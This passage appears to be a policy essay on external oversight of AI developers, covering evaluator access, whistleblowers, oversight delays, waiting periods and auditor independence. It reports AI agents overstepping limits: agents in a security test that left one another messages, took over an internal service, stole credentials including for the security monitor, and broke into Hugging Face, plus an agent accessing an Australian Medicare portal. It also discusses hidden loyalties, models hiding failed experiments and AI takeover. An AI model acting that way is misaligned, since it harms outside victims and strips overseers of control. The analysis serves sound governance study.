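In December, Apollo objected publicly. Alex Meinke, who leads its research, complained that OpenAI interpreted the pilot as covering only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company initially planned to give and was trying to influence ongoing talks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that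 Chen said the access available to evaluators included the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the disagreement is about access and how much is about bargaining.

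### Three dismissals

About six weeks before it announced the programme, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

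Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, and that he denied doing so. Wang did not link her own dismissal to evaluators, but warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next.

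OpenAI denied all this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what their published letter described, and insisted that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not give a more specific reason. Companies often have good grounds for keeping such details private, but without the details outsiders cannot judge who is right.

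The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees who don't know when helping an evaluator becomes leaking a secret have reason to hold back even help that is allowed. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff.

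It would help if a developer and its evaluators agreed in writing which subjects employees may discuss, and let an employee who is unsure ask someone outside the chain of command. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in 2024, after a dispute over non-disclosure agreements, but Transformer found it short on specific protections. Its reporting channels ran through the same legal team that would defend the company, and most staff could lose their jobs at any time, along with valuable future payouts.

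The law only partly protects staff who report dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues responsible for the problem. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR. The staff best placed to help an embedded evaluator may therefore be safer reporting to a government office that has never examined the model.

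### Boeing's employees and the aviation regulator

American aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies on insiders who are not free to speak. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe, delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives. Boeing paid and managed them, but in this work they were supposed to represent the FAA.

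In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (September 2020), the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that authorised representatives, Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, had repeatedly failed to pass important information to the agency. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, and none told the FAA.

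Boeing also discovered in 2017 that a warning light meant to show when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, but it kept delivering them. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and the FAA did not learn of the fault until after the first crash.

Pressure on the representatives may explain some of this silence. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures do not show that pressure caused any particular omission. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers, so better information alone might not have prevented the crashes.

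Boeing's representatives had far more access than Apollo has at OpenAI. They knew the aircraft, worked in the same buildings as its designers, and could ask colleagues anything. But they lacked independence, because Boeing controlled their careers. Apollo's staff do not depend on OpenAI for promotion, but they can ask only some people and learn only some things. An overseer needs somebody with both the knowledge and the freedom to use it, and neither arrangement provides one.

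In December 2020, Congress tried to make the representatives independent by requiring the FAA to approve each one individually and making it illegal for the manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with their work. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the representatives' management and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. The panel thought Boeing could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the order of layoffs. A regulator can forbid a company to punish employees for candour, but a company that decides their raises can still punish them in ways that are hard to prove.

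### When insiders defeat an outside board

Employees can also destroy an outside check. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board clearly had the legal right to do this. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* explains that the nonprofit controlled the profit-making subsidiary Altman headed, and that Microsoft, which had invested billions in the subsidiary, had no direct say in its governance. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, three did not work for the company and the fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist.

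Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that within days, about 95% of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost nobody to run it. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

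The staff had several reasons to act as they did. Many trusted Altman, the directors explained very little, and employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They protected the chief executive from the directors who were supposed to check him, using the same power that engineers would use to refuse a dangerous order. In Myerson's model, a leader's supporters can bring him down if they act together, but OpenAI's staff acted together to get Altman reinstated.

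The board had also depended on insiders for information. Sutskever had reportedly compiled about 20 examples of times he believed Altman had misled executives. An outside board without such a source might never have acted. This board did act, but it could not hold its position without the staff's support. After Altman's return, an investigation concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. According to Transformer, The Washington Post reported that the investigation gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

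Some insiders had independent views, but there were too few of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, all known for their concern about safety, appear not to have signed the letter, though Leike did call on the board to resign. By May 2024, all four had left, and OpenAI had reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. An overseer therefore needs enough staff who are both able to act and willing to support it, even when doing so costs them money or goes against a popular leader.

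Keeping a unified command while letting employees speak freely to outsiders is an awkward compromise. A unified command lets the chief executive choose whom to employ, and the people most willing to report problems are often those a chief executive would rather not employ. The compromise looks attractive because staff who can only report a problem cannot block a decision, but their reports would still slow the organisation down if they led an overseer to intervene.

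### Replacing the staff

Employees can restrain a company, or rescue its chief executive, only while the company needs them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could end that dependence. People who want to seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and some of them refuse or warn the public. If obedient AI systems can do their work, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

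Davidson and his colleagues worried about three things in particular. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people, including governments, come to rely on. And a small group could keep the strongest capabilities to itself and use them to plan and carry out a seizure of power that nobody else could resist.

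Replacing staff with AI systems would weaken outside oversight long before any coup. If AI systems replaced nine of the ten engineers in the earlier example, the evaluator's chance of hearing about the hidden failures would fall from 89% to 20%, even if the remaining engineer were no more afraid than before. A regulator would keep its legal powers but have fewer people to tell it where to look.

Replacing staff with AI systems would also remove one obstacle that OpenAI's board faced in 2023, when employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. A board that dismissed a chief executive could keep the company running, provided the systems followed the board's instructions. If they followed the chief executive's instead, the board would be worse off than OpenAI's was, because it couldn't win the systems over by explaining itself. Who holds the passwords and can change the models' instructions would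 then matter more than what the staff think.

One remedy Davidson and his colleagues proposed was to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. A developer could also have its models report illegal orders to an outside body, which would again give outsiders some warning. But whoever controls training can remove the refusal, or keep a version of the model that never had it. Models may also misunderstand what they see and report innocent people. And if a model has learned to hide failed experiments, as in the hypothetical case, an overseer can't rely on reports from copies of that model.

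They also recommended audits for hidden loyalties, and there is some evidence that these can work. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. Three teams had the model's internal parameters and training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only query the model from outside, and failed. The teams knew they were looking for something odd, and a developer hiding a real loyalty would probably work harder to conceal it. Still, the experiment suggests that such audits need the deep access that Apollo and OpenAI are arguing about.

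Other proposals would divide control among people. Davidson and colleagues wanted developers to prevent any one person from directing the most powerful systems alone, and to share capabilities and information with several independent groups. If a company's safety staff and outside overseers could use models as strong as the chief executive's, they could detect misuse more easily. These measures address the problem most directly, but they are themselves internal checks.

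A developer could also keep people in a few sensitive jobs, such as approving changes to a model's goals or reviewing the experiments it runs on its successor. A law could require this, and an inspector could check that the jobs exist. Keeping those people competent is harder. If models do nearly all the research, a reviewer may see thousands of changes a day, understand only a few, and approve the rest on trust.

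## Whether outsiders can act in time

The fourth premise is that outsiders can act in time to prevent harm or undo it. An overseer can learn everything it needs to know about a developer and still learn it too late, so testing this premise requires counting the days outsiders take to learn of a problem and act on it.

### The oversight delay

After a developer does something dangerous, an overseer has to notice it, establish the facts, decide what to do, and get the developer to comply. If the overseer takes these steps one after another, the oversight delay is

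D = n + f + d + c

where n, f, d and c are the days it spends on noticing, fact-finding, deciding and obtaining compliance. Let T be the time before the dangerous act leads to something that nobody can reverse. Outsiders act in time only if D is smaller than T.

Overseers can overlap the steps, for example by drafting an order while inspectors are still reading records, so the sum of the steps' times describes a slow overseer. The sum still shows which steps take longest. An overseer that takes 60 days to establish the facts and 2 days to decide will gain almost nothing from quicker committee meetings.

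The time outsiders have to act varies widely. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one small part of the company's systems to controlling several clusters of its computers, according to OpenAI's August technical report. No regulator or court could investigate and issue an order in that time. If a model were building its own successor, the work would take months, so an overseer that heard about the plan early would have a real chance of stopping it.

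Outsiders also have less time to act as AI development speeds up. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was that capabilities were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. At that speed, an overseer that takes 90 days to act lets through 90 × 1.9 = 171 days of progress at the old rate. To let through only 90 days' worth, it would have to act in 47 days. METR thought the true speed-up could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so a 90-day delay could let through between 117 and 270 days of progress. These figures assume that the speed-up stays constant during the delay. If AI keeps accelerating its own development, more progress would get through.

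According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Few forecasts are this short. If a takeover came that soon, an overseer with a 90-day delay could complete only two to four rounds of noticing and correcting a problem beforehand.

### Two incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case for measuring these delays. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own report.

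| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a security test. Staff investigate and let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts it down | 6 before |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | 4 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0–2 |
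| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 5 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible | 14 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | 46 |

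The public therefore waited 46 days for an independent account. METR estimates that progress across all developers has sped up by a factor of 1.4, so the wait was equivalent to about 64 days of progress at the old rate. Those 46 days cover only noticing and fact-finding, because METR and Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, could not order OpenAI to do anything.

Outsiders also depended on OpenAI for information and for the scope of their work. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but would not say when. When the reports came out, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alert of 27 June and everything OpenAI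 did from 19 July onwards, the parts that show how quickly people responded. OpenAI covered both in its own report, so the public account of them comes from the company.

When OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, the victim acted faster than any overseer. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack by 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because they had been used in the attack. This kind of discovery depends on a victim noticing, so if a model damages only its own developer's research, no outside victim will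 report it.

The main failure inside OpenAI was in responding to warning signs, not in noticing them. Two weeks before the attack, its staff knew that agents in a security test were leaving one another messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. An outside evaluator reading the same alert might have made the same mistake, but someone who was not trying to finish the tests would have had less reason to.

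A less well-documented incident took longer to reach outsiders. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Notification came on 10 September, 84 days later, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October, 110 days after the access. These dates do not show whether OpenAI took all 84 days to notice the access, or noticed earlier and was slow to tell anyone. Better monitoring would shorten a delay in noticing, and a legal deadline would shorten a delay in reporting.

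Outside reviews without an emergency have taken about as long. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, at least 69 days after the report, and its inquiry at Anthropic in the autumn lasted 78 days. The reviewers' care was valuable, but a developer could train a new model and start using it in the time such a review takes.

### A bank whose supervisors already knew

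An overseer can know about a problem and still act too late, as the Federal Reserve did when it supervised Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies. The bank failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve examined its own conduct in *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023), led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision.

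When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal demands to fix particular weaknesses), about three times as many as similar banks. On 8 March, it announced that it had sold securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. On 9 March, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and it expected requests for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

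The supervisors had noticed and investigated many of the bank's weaknesses long before the run, but they were slow to decide what to do and to get the bank to comply. They had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, which was still unfinished when depositors destroyed the bank in two days. Barr concluded that supervisors had delayed to gather more evidence when the weaknesses were already clear, and had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

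Barr also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and they might have acted sooner if they had. But the 31 findings show that an overseer can know about a fault and still not act on it, even with legal powers and staff who specialise in a single bank. Amodei's embedded evaluators would start with less authority than these supervisors had.

The authorities were much quicker after the failure. By 12 March, they had announced that all depositors would get their money back. They could do this in a weekend because they had emergency powers and plenty of money, and because the depositors' losses were financial and could be repaid. No one has an equivalent remedy for a model that has copied itself onto computers around the world.

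### Presence, triggers and automatic stops

To compare the remedies, suppose an overseer takes 30 days to notice a problem, 30 to establish the facts, 20 to decide and 10 to obtain compliance, for a total of 90. These figures are invented.

An embedded evaluator who sees alerts as they arrive might cut noticing to 5 days and fact-finding to 15, because the records and the people who can explain them are close by. That leaves 50 days, or 95 days of progress at the old rate if the speed-up is 1.9. The evaluator doesn't shorten the last two steps, which failed at Silicon Valley Bank.

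A developer that lets overseers work inside the company gives up some secrecy and a good deal of staff time. Mowshowitz thought that the companies' promises of employee-like access had not fully held up in practice, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. The overseers also lose some independence, since evaluators who spend every day with a company's engineers may come to share their view of which alerts matter.

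Outsiders can act faster if the overseer and the developer agree in advance what consequence a particular event will have, so that nobody has to argue about it during an emergency. After the attack, OpenAI announced that it is developing similar triggers for escalation, based on the severity of an event. They cover unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get past security controls. OpenAI also wants to settle who has the right to pause or end the affected work. The alert of 27 June involved both kinds of behaviour, so a firm rule would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the attack. However, these are internal rules that OpenAI can change, and an outside overseer would need triggers that the developer could not rewrite.

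In the invented example, triggers might cut the time needed to decide from 20 days to 2. Together with continuous presence, they would reduce the whole delay to 32 days, during which there would be as much progress as in 61 days at the old rate.

A trigger works only if it measures the right thing. Since 1991, American law has required supervisors to take increasingly strong measures as a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank did not set off these triggers before the run, because its official capital figure left out most of the losses on bonds it still owned. A trigger for AI might similarly depend on a test that a model has learned to recognise. Legislators can also set a trigger so late that it is useless. The Frontier Act, one of several bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), would let the US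 commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An overseer that needs even 32 days to act would probably be too slow to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

Triggers can also be set too early. Most alarms will then turn out to be harmless, and a developer that loses a week of training to each one will press for weaker triggers or learn to stay just below them.

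Automatic stops use software to halt the work, so nobody has to decide to stop it or wait for compliance. American stock exchanges already use them, halting trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7% in a day. Automatic stops are the only remedy here that could act before a 13-hour attack is over. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. That would shorten the wait for compliance, but somebody would still have to decide to use them.

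The July incident exposed two weaknesses of automatic stops. First, a capable model may attack the mechanism. The secrets that agents obtained from OpenAI's systems on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A stop that an overseer relies on should therefore run on equipment the model can't reach. Second, a stop is useful only if someone is careful about restarting. It gives people time to investigate, but OpenAI used only two days. The company shut down the compromised service on 5 July, repaired the faults it had found, and resumed its tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day by another route.

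Who may restart the work matters as much as what stops it. An automatic stop only delays a determined chief executive who can restart the work alone. If the overseer has to agree to the restart, the arrangement becomes a form of prior approval.

### Prior approval

Prior approval makes the developer wait for the overseer's decision, though it doesn't speed up the overseer. If the overseer needs 90 days to examine a plan to let a model build its own successor, the project starts 90 days later instead of going ahead unexamined. For irreversible acts, this is much better than trying to catch up afterwards.

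Outside oversight helps only if the overseer can tell a safe step from a dangerous one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they argued that deciding model by model is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They feared that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agreed that disputed judgements were unavoidable. He still thought the government should be able to block the training or use of a model, because the alternative was to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

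If the law requires an overseer's approval before a new model may work on its successor, the chief executive also loses the final decision about that step. The overseer still can't propose anything, so it remains a forum in Bovens's sense. In practice, though, it will influence more than the final decision. The chief executive will ask informally what the overseer would accept and drop plans it would refuse. The overseer will attach conditions, such as a smaller training run or a different monitoring system, so it will have helped design the project it later has to judge.

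Requiring outside approval slows decisions, lets more people know the developer's plans, and makes responsibility harder to trace, so it gives up part of what the proposal was meant to keep. If the successor system turns out to be dangerous, the chief executive can point to the approval, much as Hamilton said the governor of New York could blame his council. An overseer that has approved a project also has a reason to play down its faults.

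Defenders of a unified command can reply that only a few irreversible steps need approval. A developer makes thousands of decisions a week about staff, experiments, products and repairs, and nearly all of them would stay under a single command. Perhaps three or four a year would need approval, such as letting a much more capable model build its successor, or publishing a model's parameters so that anyone could copy it. Nobody would need approval to stop anything, so the chief executive could still shut down a runaway model in minutes.

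This reply is largely convincing, but somebody has to decide which steps are irreversible, and the most important one may not look like a step at all. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei described AI's role in building its successors as a broad spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement, and the successor would do the same. A developer could move along this spectrum a little each week without ever making a decision that obviously needed approval. An overseer could lengthen the list of steps that need approval, but each addition would further weaken the single command.

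### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a way to draw a line on that spectrum. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

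A waiting period lengthens T, the time before harm becomes irreversible, without changing the oversight delay. Its main drawback is that it also delays useful research, though a dominant developer with no close rival could accept this more easily than a company in a race.

Researchers have tried to estimate how much time it would buy. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, while Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model of how quickly AI might take off. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

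| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and for the longer wait he generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The two analyses also rest on the same group's modelling, so their agreement adds little confidence. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days if other research continued, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

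The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would make research 1.2 times as fast. Over a 60-day wait, the researchers miss 60 × 0.2 = 12 days' worth of work at the old speed. They could do that work in 10 days with the new model, so that is how far the wait sets them back. Over ten generations of models, these delays would add up to roughly 100 days.

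Critics took figures like these as proof that the proposal is too weak. Gould and Bostock pointed out that it would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how inadequate he found the 14-day offer. The critics are right about the total delay, but for an overseer the more important number is how long it has to examine each model before the developer uses it to work on the next one.

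On that measure, 14 days is shorter than any of the delays measured above for outsiders. An independent account of the Hugging Face attack took 46 days, and notification of the Australian Medicare incident took 84. A 90-day period would have covered both, the second by only six days. If the invented overseer needs 90 days, a 60-day wait doesn't help, because the overseer still finishes a month late. If presence and triggers have cut its delay to 32 days but there is no waiting period, the developer may already have put the new model to work. The two measures complement each other here, because with both the overseer finishes four weeks early.

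Someone also has to check that the developer really waits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date for its next model or will see when training starts. The author concedes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to verify because it exempts work on safety, security and alignment, and Anthropic itself decides where that work ends and capabilities research begins. A law that left this line to the developer would have the same gap, which an embedded evaluator is probably best placed to close.

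A fixed waiting period undermines a single command less than prior approval does, because the chief executive knows the rule in advance, can plan around it and needs nobody's consent. But it is crude, because a harmless model waits as long as a dangerous one. Amodei's answer was to let an agency lengthen the period. If the agency can do so repeatedly unless the developer persuades it not to, however, the waiting period becomes prior approval, since the agency decides when the developer may proceed.

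## Whether outsiders can make a dominant developer comply

A waiting period or an approval rule works only if the developer obeys it. The fifth premise is that outsiders can compel obedience even when the developer would lose a lot by obeying. Suppose an overseer learns in time that the chief executive in the hypothetical case plans to let a model build its own successor, and orders the company to wait. The chief executive might comply, but might also stall, end the overseer's access, appeal to friends in government or carry on. The overseer's options then depend largely on how much it needs the company's goodwill.

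### Five questions for any overseer

Madison wanted each department of government to have "a will of its own". For an outside overseer, five questions test for one:

1. Who appoints it?
2. Who can remove it?
3. Who pays it?
4. Who controls its information?
5. What can it stop?

Appointment, removal and pay show whether the developer can punish an overseer for an unwelcome finding. Control of information shows whether the overseer could reach such a finding without the developer's help. The power to stop the developer from acting also affects independence, because an evaluator without it has to persuade the company and so has to stay on good terms with it.

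Outside oversight that is strong in some respects can still fail because of one weakness. The NSA did not appoint or pay the judges of the American surveillance court, and they could refuse its requests. But the NSA was able to mislead them for years because they relied on it for the facts. Oversight also has to hold up during a dispute, but a developer that invites evaluators in may be free to send them away when one arises.

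An overseer that does badly on these questions risks capture, most obviously through money, such as fees or the hope of a job. The law professor James Kwak described another route in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). Regulators may come to share an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire their status or know them socially. They can be captured this way and still be honest, which makes the capture hard for them to notice.

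### Evaluators

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with AI companies, and no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations, let them disagree in public, and have only a limited time to redact findings, which it could do only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators would have the same access as the company's senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees, and could speak directly to its board. They would also be protected against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding.

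The signatories included Jeremie Harris, one of the two brothers who had warned that checks would slow a superintelligence project. The signatories called embedded evaluation a complement to other outside oversight.

The arrangements that followed were weaker than what the letter asked for. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, and OpenAI had a list of approved contacts for Apollo. The letter also left one gap, since a company could meet all the letter's conditions and still choose its own evaluators.

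A developer that chooses its own evaluator can face fewer objections even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three honest evaluators differ in strictness and would object to 20%, 50% and 80% of a developer's plans. If someone else assigns one at random, the developer can expect objections to half its plans. If the developer chooses, it can pick the most lenient and face objections to only 20%.

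Evaluators also admit to feeling pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Californian legislator who wrote laws on AI auditors, says she hears evaluators say "we want them to let us back in". At a state senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR described "soft pressure" to keep on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

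The best evidence on how to reduce this pressure comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to hire private auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with the state's regulator. Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experimenters assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

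The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The rechecks may have mattered most, and they are harder to copy in AI. A second inspector can measure smoke again, but two experts may disagree in good faith about whether a model is deceptive. Still, the result supports taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the developer. The Californian expert group that reported in November suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed, as Jefferson Public Radio reported. She wanted to avoid repeating the mistake of the bond-rating business before 2008, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

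Several proposals would also license evaluators, so that a government could put a lax one out of business. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, takes this approach. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the model behind the bill, praised the power to revoke a licence when an evaluator's work "does not hold up in the field". That threat works well where failures are frequent. But catastrophes are rare, so an evaluator that is careless about them could keep its licence for years, and the catastrophe that exposed it might be very large.

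Legal duties also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Under all these schemes, evaluators only report their findings, and someone else has to act on them.

### Inspectors

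Nuclear power stations have had something like embedded evaluators since the late 1970s. The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every working plant. Its rules give them "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of regular employees, and forbid plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. Plants pay for the system through compulsory fees, but Congress sets the NRC's budget, so no plant can cut an inspector's pay. Inspectors may stay at one site for at most seven years, partly to keep them from growing too close to its managers. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down.

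These are good answers to all five questions, but the agency still gave way in a serious case. In 2001 it had reason to suspect cracks in parts of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and wanted an inspection by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the owner objected and the agency agreed to wait until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's coolant. Nobody was hurt. The agency's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The rules had protected the inspectors' independence but could not make senior officials use their power.

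Capture has been documented for longer among bank examiners. After the financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, what the bank's supervisors had done wrong. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on confidential interviews with staff. Many thought that supervisors had deferred too much to banks, and so had looked for problems and followed them up less forcefully. One said that capture had set in within three weeks. Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors.

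Interviews after a disaster are weak evidence, because people explain failures with whatever theory is available. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, provides stronger evidence by comparing how federal and state examiners rated the same American banks. The two take turns examining certain banks on a fixed timetable, so the banks can't choose their examiner. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the researchers found no support for the popular theory that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them.

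Rotation makes inspectors less likely to go easy on a company out of friendship, but it would do little about their concern for the local economy. It also loses knowledge. METR's researchers changed their minds several times during eleven weeks at Anthropic, and a newcomer would have to repeat much of that learning. Seven years would be a very long posting in AI, but inspectors on short postings would leave just as they began to understand the company. A compromise would be to stagger postings so that an experienced inspector always overlaps with a new one.

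### Outside boards

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board, the best-known outside board in the technology industry. The board began taking cases in 2020 and can order Meta to restore or remove particular posts. Meta picked the first co-chairs, who then helped it pick other members. The company funds the board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for the member's decisions on cases.

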